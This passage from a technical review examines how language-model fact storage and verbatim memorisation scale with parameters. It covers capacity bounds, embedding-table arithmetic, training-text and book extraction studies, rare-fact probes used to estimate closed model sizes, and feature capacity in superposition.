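Training can't be the whole explanation, because the layer of width 19 has too few parameters to store all the facts in the largest dataset. A dataset with N facts and n entities carries N log₂ n bits. The largest has 16,640 entities, so each fact carries 14.02 bits and the whole dataset carries about 700,000. The layer has 12 × 19² + 15 × 19 = 4,617 parameters, and each would need to store 152 bits to hold all the facts. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the layer could hold only 148,000 bits.

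The only other trained parameters are in the embedding table, which has a 19-entry row for each of the 16,640 entities and three relations, or 316,217 parameters in total. Including these, the model has 320,834 parameters and stores 2.18 bits per parameter.

| Facts (N) | Entities (n) | Smallest width | Parameters in the layer | Parameters in the table | Bits per layer parameter | Bits per parameter overall |
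|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 3.3 | 183 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 260 | 9.0 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 2,080 | 14.3 | 2,680 | 29,856 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 16,640 | 19.0 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

Basareh and colleagues also report that overall bits per parameter rise over the five smallest datasets and then stay between 2.04 and 2.19 over the six largest. The lack-of-fit test rejects curves that keep rising and accepts ones that level off. So the information stored grew faster than the parameter count, but only up to about 7,000 parameters. Between the last two rows of the table, the number of facts grew more slowly than the number of parameters (8-fold compared with 9.9-fold), because picking one object out of more candidates takes more bits.

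"Exponential in width" and "linear in all parameters" are therefore compatible. In the largest dataset, an entity has three objects worth 14 bits each, and its row stores those 42 bits in 19 numbers, or 2.2 bits per number. If each number holds a fixed amount, the row's length must grow in proportion to log n. The number of rows grows in proportion to N, so the table grows as N log N, as does the information. A slightly wider model can hold many more facts here only because it also has many more rows.

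For 15 billion facts, as many as Wikidata has, the fitted formula gives a width of about 54 and a layer of 36,000 parameters. But with three facts per entity, the table would have 5 billion rows and 270 billion parameters. This extrapolates the formula far beyond its range, and real facts are not random, but the table's size is within a factor of four of the estimate from Lu and colleagues.

The constant may well depend on the architecture. Basareh and colleagues repeated the width experiment with OLMo-3, a more recent design, on datasets of up to 6,240 facts. For the largest dataset, OLMo-3 needed a width of only 6, while GPT-2 needed 14.3. This means OLMo-3 stored about 5 bits per parameter if it used one embedding table for both input and output, as the GPT-2 models did, or about half that if it used two.

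Parameter count also explains most of the gain Basareh and colleagues found from adding layers. With the width fixed at 8, going from 1 layer to 16 raised the largest memorisable dataset from 730 facts to 4,850, a factor of 6.6. The test rejects linear growth with depth but doesn't distinguish a logarithm from a power law with exponent 0.65. Deeper models took more of the 40,000 training steps to converge, so longer training might help them. Yet capacity was 2.0 bits per parameter with 1 layer, 1.9 with 16, and between 1.9 and 2.4 at intermediate depths.

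At 2 bits per parameter, an entity's row of 8 parameters holds 16 bits. The entity's three objects take about 24 bits in the smaller dataset and 32 in the larger one. The layers have to store the remaining 8 bits per entity in the smaller dataset and 16 in the larger one, so each added layer covers fewer entities than the one before.

### How facts get into the embeddings

A count shows that the facts must be in the table. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe how a model can read them out, and find this mechanism in trained models. In their construction for N subjects and R relations, a subject's embedding consists of R blocks, each containing a code for the answer to one relation. The feedforward network passes on only the block that matches the relation in the question, so it doesn't need to store any facts. An embedding width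 of 6R log N + 1 is enough, and the feedforward network can also be small. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total parameter count is similar to that of designs that store facts in the layers, because their construction only moves the facts into the embeddings.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer models on random facts, once with trainable embeddings and once with the subject embeddings frozen at random values. For 16 relations and 4,096 subjects, the trainable version needed a width of 128 or less and the frozen version needed 512. They also varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768, with 8 relations, and looked for the smallest width that gave 95 percent accuracy. With trainable embeddings, this width grew as the logarithm of N. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N when the feedforward network had a fixed inner width, and roughly as √N when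 the inner width grew along with the model. Both frozen-embedding results make sense if the feedforward parameters have to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues. After training, they froze everything except the subject embeddings, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and calculated embeddings that encode the new answers. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so it had evidently learned to select answers rather than store particular ones.

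The errors of models that are too narrow fit this account. With 16 relations and widths of 24 to 48, between 78 and 84 percent of errors gave the right subject's attribute for a different relation, as if a question about someone's birthplace returned their employer. The rate expected by chance is 0.37 percent. The blocks had to share dimensions, and the network could no longer separate them cleanly.

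### What the theoretical bounds assume

Theorists have proved one law in which fact storage grows in proportion to parameter count and another in which it appears to grow much faster. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, showed that about √N parameters are enough for a transformer to memorise N sequences with one label each, and that no transformer can do it with substantially fewer. (This and the following statements ignore logarithmic factors.) At that rate, a million facts would need only about a thousand parameters.

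However, each of those parameters needs about √N bits of precision, or a thousand bits in this example. The construction packs many labels into the binary digits of a single number, then uses a network about √N layers deep and 14 wide to read off the right digits. The model still takes about N bits in total, which Kajitsuka and Sato point out is the minimum for N arbitrary yes-or-no labels. They also show that with N^ε bits per parameter, for some ε between 0 and ½, the construction takes about N^(1−ε) parameters. At ordinary fixed precision, ε is 0 and the number of parameters is linear in N.

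Their main theorem takes the input vectors as given and requires them to be a minimum distance apart. An embedding table adds a term proportional to the vocabulary size. Basareh and colleagues observe that their layer's parameter count grows as (log N)², more slowly than √N. This doesn't break the lower bound, because the layer still has well over √N parameters (4,617 against 223 for the largest dataset). They also adapt the embeddings to the facts, so the table's parameters have to be counted too.

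In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) made nearly the opposite assumptions. Their embeddings are random and fixed before anyone knows the facts, and their parameters need only a few bits each. They store links between input and output vectors by adding them together in a single matrix. Multiplying the matrix by one input returns the linked output plus some noise, because random vectors overlap slightly. A matrix with m² entries can hold about m² links before the noise obscures the outputs. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if either its attention or its feedforward parameters grow in proportion to the number of facts. Their parameter count excludes the embeddings, which is fair here because random vectors chosen in advance contain no information about the facts.

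| Work | Embeddings | Precision | Growth with N facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kajitsuka and Sato | Given in advance | About √N bits per parameter | Parameters as √N, total bits as N |
| Nichani and colleagues | Random and fixed | A few bits per parameter | Layer parameters as N |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Trained, one row per subject | Ordinary training | Width as log N, table as N log N |
| Basareh and colleagues | Trained, one row per entity | Ordinary training | Width as log N, table as N log N |

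### Models with a fixed vocabulary

Language models spell out names with tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so learning about a new person or company doesn't add a row to the embedding table. Lu and colleagues trained such models and counted only the parameters outside the embeddings. One would expect the number of stored facts to grow linearly with that count, because the layers have to hold the additional facts.

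A further experiment by Basareh and colleagues shows fact storage shifting from the table to the layer. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the mix from 9,216 entities and 1 relation to 96 of each, which cut the vocabulary 48-fold. The smallest successful width rose from 6 to 45, with a peak of 46.3 just before the end. By the formulas above, the table's share of the parameters fell from 99 to 26 percent, yet bits per parameter changed only from 2.2 to 1.8. In these small models, the layer and the table therefore seem to store facts roughly equally well.

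Basareh and colleagues did not test how width grows with N when the table has a fixed size, but arithmetic excludes logarithmic growth in the long run. By the counting bound, a model with V tokens, L layers and b bits per parameter must satisfy

b × (12Lm² + Vm) ≥ N log₂ n

for N facts that each have n possible answers. If V, L and b stay the same while N increases, m eventually has to grow at least as fast as √N. The parameter count must then grow at least in proportion to N. Better training can raise the number of facts per parameter towards the ceiling set by b, but only by a constant factor.

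Released models show a weaker form of the arrangement that Ravfogel and colleagues found in their small ones. They tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, by fitting a linear map for each relation from the activation vector at the end of a name to the answer. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the embedding layer and 0.69 at the best layer, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. The best layer was usually 50 to 80 percent of the way through the network. This suggests that the early and middle layers build up a vector of answers for a name from facts stored largely in their own weights. The evidence is correlational, because the transplant experiment covers only the small models.

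### Facts that follow from other facts

Basareh and colleagues also built structured datasets. In one, every relation works in both directions, like "sibling of", so half of the facts follow from the other half. In another, the third relation combines the first two, as "grandmother of" combines "mother of" and "parent of". From 360 facts upward, models could memorise both kinds of dataset at a smaller width than they needed for random facts. This advantage disappeared with the restricted hyperparameter search. When some facts were far more frequent than others, as in real text, the width needed grew in much the same way.

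Lu and colleagues had found little saving of this kind. They trained models on facts stated forwards and backwards. After 1,000 passes, the models remembered about as much when both directions covered the same companies as when the backward facts covered other companies, although the first set contains much less information. A fact that follows from two others, such as the difference in longitude between two companies, also took up as much capacity as an unrelated fact. Only closely matched attributes of a single company, such as its type and its type code, were easier to learn together. Less thorough tuning may explain part of the disagreement. The tasks also differ, since a backward question in the company data uses a different template and requires a full company name as the answer, whereas the sibling facts use the same relation and single tokens in both directions.

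A model that stores facts efficiently may still need more room to combine them. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed chains such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" for a model that must answer without writing out intermediate steps. They proved that, for N entities and R relations, the layers and the embedding table together need at least (R − 1) × N log₂(N/e) bits, where e ≈ 2.718, so the layers can be small only if the table is large. They give two designs for chains of k steps. The first uses feedforward networks with an inner width proportional to NR to look up each step in turn. The second stores the answer to every possible chain in the embeddings, so with 10 relations and two steps, each row must hold about 100 answers instead of 10. If the model may write down the intermediate answer (the wife's name), it can then look up her row in the table, and each row needs only the 10 direct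 answers.

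## How memorisation of real training text changes with model size

Researchers can't control exactly what a model has to learn from real training text, as they can with random strings and invented facts. Nobody chose how often each passage occurs, and a good model can guess part of any passage. Researchers therefore usually measure how much of its training text a finished model can reproduce. Larger models reproduce more, but differences in training can matter as much as differences in size.

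### Prompting with the training text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used the same kind of extraction test as Morris and colleagues. They gave the model a training passage without its last 50 tokens (about 25 words) and let it continue by always picking the most likely next token. The passage counted as extractable if the continuation matched the missing tokens exactly.

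Carlini and colleagues tested whether GPT-Neo models could complete passages from their training text when prompted with the preceding tokens. GPT-Neo is a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Heavily repeated passages are scarce in a random sample, so the researchers balanced theirs by passage length and number of copies. On this sample, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies and with the length of the prompt. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent after 450, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that a passage is missing from the weights.

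Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models complete more training passages simply because they are better at guessing. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

The effect of size is much smaller on typical text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the smallest GPT-Neo model completed 4 percent and the largest 7 percent. The largest GPT-2 model completed 2 percent, which is a rough estimate of how many passages a model can complete by guessing. After subtracting that 2 percent, the largest GPT-Neo model completed only about 2.5 times as many passages as the smallest, despite having 48 times as many parameters. On random data, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count,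 so most of the added capacity on real text must go to things that this test doesn't detect, such as partly remembered passages, facts and general patterns.

Training data can matter more than model size. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models from Meta whose training text overlapped with the Pile but had most duplicates removed. Larger OPT models again memorised more, but the one with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. They could not tell whether this was due to the removal of duplicates or the different mix of text. A cleaner comparison used three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, removing exact duplicates before training cut the extractable share from 3.6 to 1.2 percent.

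### Same text, different sizes

The Pythia models, introduced in *Pythia* (2023), make it easier to isolate the effect of size because they were all trained on the Pile in the same order. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compared seven of them, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that larger models still memorised more sequences.

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models memorise training data faster, which may partly explain why they recall more of it. If two models of different sizes stop training after the same number of tokens, the larger one is further along in memorising the data, so a gap in recall doesn't show how much each could eventually hold.

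Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether trial runs that use less compute can predict which sequences a large Pythia model will memorise. If so, a developer could remove private data before the full run. They fitted scaling laws for these predictions and worked out how to use a given amount of compute to catch the largest share of the memorised sequences. The sequences a small model memorises can't provide a complete list, because the large model memorises more.

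The all-or-nothing test also makes memorisation look more sudden than it is. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed Pythia through training and counted matching tokens as well as complete matches. By step 10,000, about 7 percent of the way through, the model already predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in the sequences it would later reproduce, almost double the figure for the comparison sequences. It reproduced the full sequences exactly only later, once it got the last few tokens right.

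### Planting text in the training data

Researchers studying existing models can't easily tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was frequent or because it was simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by planting text in the training data and randomising how often each item appeared, between 0 and 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the plain text and another on the same text with planted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They also removed documents that matched the planted items from the web text so that the counts would be right.

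At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled more than the smaller one on every task, and its recall became measurable at fewer copies. When the training text increased from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, recall rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly all tasks. The extra text competes for the same parameters, but it also puts more training between one copy and the next, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

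Six further models with 1 billion parameters were trained on the planted text during only part of the run. Text planted only in the first quarter was forgotten by the end of training, but planting it only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies over the whole run. This seems to contradict *Pythia*, which found that a sequence's position in the training order did not affect whether the model memorised it. The results probably differ because natural passages with many copies recur throughout training, so the position of any one copy matters little.

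The planted text was also small compared with the models' capacity. It came to 79.9 million tokens, including all copies. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a token carries at most 16 bits, so the total is below 1.3 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold 3.6 billion bits, enough for all the planted text. But training on other text erased what the model had learned early on. Low recall therefore doesn't imply that an item was too large to fit.

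Measured recall also depends heavily on the question. When the training data included 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail almost every time if given most of the text, but did much worse if given only the person's name. In another pair of runs, Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies with paraphrases. At high copy counts, the larger model trained on paraphrases answered name-only questions more accurately than the model trained on identical copies. Varied wording seems to have helped it learn the facts in a form it could use elsewhere, an advantage that a test of word-for-word recall would not detect.

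### Whole books

Average extraction rates can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They picked 100 books at random and chose the rest to include well-known titles, obscure ones and books by authors suing Meta.

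Every 10 characters through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. This threshold is extremely high for text a model hasn't seen. In one novel published after the models' training ended, no passage came within ten orders of magnitude of it, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

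Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, had memorised only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but passages above the probability threshold covered 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table gives the share of two books covered by passages that each model produces with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
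|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover *Harry Potter* in a single run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first six tokens and used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable. The model generated nearly the whole 304-page book from its own previous output. The researchers intervened only to add a new chapter heading when the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. In a later paper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative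 AI Models* (2026), some of the same researchers explain that the model's probabilities are so concentrated on the original wording that its output keeps following the text throughout the book.

Smaller models generally memorised less, but size explains little of the variation among the large ones. Passages above the 0.1 percent threshold covered 49 percent of *The Alchemist* for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, although the latter two may not have been trained on the full book. Llama 3.1 70B is only 8 percent larger than Llama 1 65B, and both were trained on Books3, but newer Llama versions typically memorised more than older ones in the same size class.

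A single book would take up little of Llama 3.1 70B's capacity. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or 2.2 million bits at 8 bits per character. At 2 bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters could hold about 65,000 books of that length without compression. So length is very unlikely to be the reason the model didn't retain the novel *Sandman Slim*.

The number of copies is a better explanation, since quotations and pirated copies of popular books are common on the web. *Hubble* supports this. When Wei and colleagues planted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, the smaller model memorised both equally well, and the larger one memorised the popular ones only slightly better.

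### Rare facts

Recall of rare facts also rises with model size, though recalling a fact is different from reciting a passage. A model can learn a founding date from many differently worded sentences and state it in its own words. The widest comparison is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li of Pine AI released in April 2026 and later revised. It has 1,400 questions on topics such as the founding years of museums, the locations of obscure places and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li tried to exclude questions a model could answer by reasoning.

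He sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark model that answers it correctly, and to the seventh tier if none does. The last column below shows how accuracy changes with size across 93 openly released models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Tier | First landmark model to answer | Landmark's parameters | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
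|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | – | 2.2 points |

Accuracy rises slowly with model size on the easiest tier, because even small models know most of the answers, and on the hardest tier, because even large models know few of them. Accuracy on each tier in between follows an S-shaped curve, and the curves for rarer facts start to climb at larger sizes. The average of the curves is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count, and it rises 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

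This slow rise is compatible with the linear growth in stored facts that Lu and colleagues measured. Every tier has 200 questions, but there are far more obscure facts than famous ones, so a 10-point gain on a hard tier represents many more facts than the same gain on an easy one.

How often a fact appears in text also matters. Li had no direct count of this, but for 78 questions, views of the relevant English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Prominence also helps some facts more than others. Texts about a famous bridge, for example, nearly always name it but seldom mention when it opened. For the most prominent group of places and institutions, models supplied the name 73 percent of the time but the founding or opening year only 47 percent. For the most obscure group, the figures were 30 and 26 percent.

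### Estimating undisclosed model sizes

Li used the straight line in reverse, to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. His published estimates correspond to

score ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(P in billions)

A score of 72 percent therefore implies about 1 trillion parameters. The line explains 91 percent of the variation in scores among the 93 open models. To test it, Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from a line fitted to the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90 percent prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the revised version gives 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

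The original April version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, but his code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. Small models guess wrongly more often, so this raised their scores and made the fitted line of score against model size too flat, which inflated the estimates for the highest-scoring models. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion.

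Li accepted the criticism. He replied that different reasonable scoring choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 questions.

The remaining errors are large because the line is so flat. One percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by about 16 percent, so anything that affects a model's answers without affecting what it stores can badly distort the estimate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, it declined to answer 85 percent of the questions, compared with 15 percent for the older model. Taken literally, the difference in score would make Sonnet 4 about 22 times smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 17.3 points when it could reason before answering,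 which raises its estimated size 12-fold even though its weights did not change.

The line is also least certain for the largest models, since only two sizes in the calibration set reach a trillion parameters. The choice of questions also introduces a bias, because Li discarded any question that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also helps make scores rise with size. Leaving out individual models doesn't remove this bias, because the questions stay the same.

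The comparison of total and active parameters in mixture-of-experts models is also weaker than it first looked. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that active counts in the sample cover a narrow range, which lowers their correlation with the scores. In the first version, the typical error was only modestly larger using active parameters (a factor of 1.69) than using total parameters (a factor of 1.49).

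At a given size, newer open models recall no more rare facts than older ones, a finding that held in every variation Sturb and LawrenceC tried. In the revised data, from September 2023 to June 2026, the trend was 0.13 points per month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on reasoning tests at fixed size rose quickly over the same period. So general improvements in training have not, on average, reduced the number of parameters needed to store facts.

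### More recall without more room per item

A recall test usually counts an item only if the model gets all of it right. A larger model that completes twice as many passages as a smaller one may store twice as many items, using the same capacity for each, or it may only have filled in the last few bits missing from passages the smaller model had partly memorised. The number of correct completions is the same in both cases.

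Probabilities give more detail about memorisation than counts do. A model that gives the right 50 tokens a probability of 50 percent is 1 bit short of certainty, and one that gives them 0.1 percent is about 10 bits short. Llama 3.1 70B was within 1 bit of certainty on passages covering 43 percent of *Harry Potter*, compared with 4.4 percent for Llama 1 65B. The newer model holds more information about each passage, and since the two are almost the same size, the gain must come from training. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Llama 3.1 70B and its successor Llama 3.3 70B also recall as many rare facts as typical models about four times their size.

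Comparisons between sizes have a similar problem even when the training text is the same. In the *Hubble* experiments, the larger model needed fewer copies to reach a given level of recall. It may have had more room for each item, but it may also have learned more from each copy or forgotten less before the next one. Extra copies or longer training could have raised the smaller model's recall too. Results also depend on when training stops. In *Pythia*, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more showed a link between accuracy on a task and how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. This link appeared only after 45 percent of training, although the number of parameters was the same throughout.

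To separate these explanations, an experiment has to fix the number of exposures and count how many complete facts each model can hold, as Lu and colleagues did with their table of companies. They found that the number of facts grew linearly with model size, so larger models had about as many parameters per fact as smaller ones.

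## How much room a layer gives each feature

Even if larger models have as many parameters per fact as smaller ones, they may have fewer dimensions per feature, because width grows much more slowly than parameter count. Whether this is a problem depends on how many features there are, how many are active at once and how later layers read them.

### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied the problem in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of F artificial features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than F, and then tries to recover it:

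h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction, b shifts each value by a constant, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers designate as important.

With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature always active, the network stored the five most important features in a dimension each and did not store the other fifteen. A version without the ReLU did the same however rare the features were. With the ReLU and rare features, the network stored more than five. As features became rarer, it first stored the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more crowded arrangements.

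Elhage and colleagues also tested a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As long as features far outnumbered dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the room for each learned feature stayed the same.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why it can help for features to share space in a layer. Shi and colleagues take two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a layer that holds a single number, h.

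One option is to store the first feature and always report the second as 0. This is wrong whenever the second feature is active, so the average squared error is p. The other option is to store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, so that a positive h means the first feature is active and a negative h means the second is. This is correct if at most one feature is active. If both are active, they cancel to give h = 0, and the network misses both. That happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the average squared error is 2p².

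Sharing is better when 2p² is less than p, which means p is below ½. For features that are active 1 percent of the time, dropping one gives an error of 0.01, while sharing gives 0.0002. This comparison slightly favours sharing, because guessing the missing feature's average value would lower the error of dropping it from p to p(1 − p). With that correction, this sharing scheme is better only when p is below ⅓.

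The scheme depends on the ReLU. As p approaches zero, the ReLU readings account for nearly all of the variation in each feature. The best linear reading accounts for exactly half of it at any p, because the other feature contributes just as much to h. A linear probe, which is a linear readout that researchers fit to activations, can therefore score poorly even when the feature is present.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks that had two features and only one dimension to store them in, varying how rare both features were and how important the second one was. As these changed, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, storing both features in the dimension, and giving the second feature the whole dimension.

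### Measuring a feature's share

To put a number on a feature's share of a layer, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined feature capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including feature i itself, which contributes ‖wᵢ‖⁴. If no other direction overlaps with wᵢ, that is the only nonzero term and the capacity is 1. Each overlap increases the denominator and so reduces the capacity. A feature that the layer does not represent has a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues had already used the same quantity, which they called "dimensionality", and found that its values in their trained networks cluster at a few simple fractions.

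| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In the triangle, for example, each direction overlaps by −½ with each of the other two, so its capacity is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

In every row, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that they can never add up to more. Write all the overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ in a square table with F rows and F columns. Because the directions have only m dimensions, the rows of this table lie in a space of at most m dimensions, even though each row has F entries. Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between row i and the i-th coordinate axis. Since the row lies in the smaller space, this can't exceed the squared length of the axis's projection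 onto that space. The squared lengths of all F projections add up to the dimension of the space, so

C₁ + C₂ + … + C_F ≤ m

and the average capacity is at most m/F. For a million features, that is about 0.001 at width 1,024 and 0.016 at width 16,384. If the wider layer also has 16 times as many features, the average is back at 0.001 and nothing is gained.

When features far outnumber dimensions, arranging their directions carefully gives them little more capacity on average than choosing the directions at random. Random directions have an average capacity of roughly m/(m + F), where m is the number of dimensions and F is the number of features. For a million features at width 1,024, this is within about 0.1 percent of the maximum. Arrangement matters more when there are fewer features per dimension. With twice as many features as dimensions, random directions get about ⅓ each, whereas opposite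 pairs get ½.

Another limitation of capacity is that it measures only how the feature directions overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores "cat" and "happy" along directions 60 degrees apart. Each has a capacity of 0.8, yet a readout at right angles to the "happy" direction recovers "cat" without error, and one at right angles to the "cat" direction does the same for "happy". All features can be read without error in this way only if there are no more features than dimensions.

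### Which features get the room

A layer can divide its dimensions unequally, so the average capacity per feature reveals little about any one feature. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best division for a small network that has to compute a sum of squared features, each multiplied by its importance vᵢ. In that division, all features that share dimensions would benefit equally from a little more capacity. Features that would still benefit more than this get a whole dimension each, and features that would never benefit as much get no capacity.

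Take features that are active a tenth of the time, with values spread evenly around zero. The general formula of Scherlis and colleagues then becomes

Cᵢ = (17vᵢ/λ − 2) / 15

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Here λ is the importance at which a feature earns a whole dimension, and it falls as the layer gets wider. A feature with half that importance gets 0.43 of a dimension, and one with a tenth of it gets none. If the layer becomes wide enough to halve λ, the first feature has a dimension to itself and the second enters with 0.09. So in this model extra width does two things at once, admitting new features and giving existing ones more room.

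Here too, features share dimensions only if they are rarely active. If they are active more than 60 percent of the time, each one gets either a whole dimension or none.

How often a feature occurs also affects how much room it gets. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active 5 percent of the time, the network arranged them as a pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it, and making it rarer brought them closer. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing that feature and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. If real models behave similarly, common concepts get far more capacity than average and rare ones far less. However, Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are at least partly specific to their toy model.

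### Noise from other active features

A feature with a capacity of 0.001 may still be usable, because only features active at the same time interfere with it. This interference is easy to estimate if directions are random.

The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so in m dimensions each squared entry is 1/m on average. The overlap between two random directions behaves like one such entry, which gives it a mean square of 1/m. If k other features are active with strength 1, each adds an overlap that is as likely to be positive as negative. The mean squares add up to k/m, so the typical error in a reading is

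noise ≈ √(k/m)

With 100 active features, the noise is 0.31 at width 1,024 and 0.08 at width 16,384. An active feature should read 1 and an inactive one 0, so a later layer could treat anything above ½ as active. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 5.5 percent of inactive features exceed ½ in the narrower layer. With a million features, that gives about 55,000 false alarms per token. The wider layer would produce about one false alarm every 13,000 tokens.

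| Width (m) | Features (F) | Active at once (k) | Highest average capacity | Noise | False alarms per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 million | 100 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 55,000 |
| 16,384 | 1 million | 100 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.00008 |
| 16,384 | 16 million | 100 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 16,384 | 16 million | 1,600 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 880,000 |

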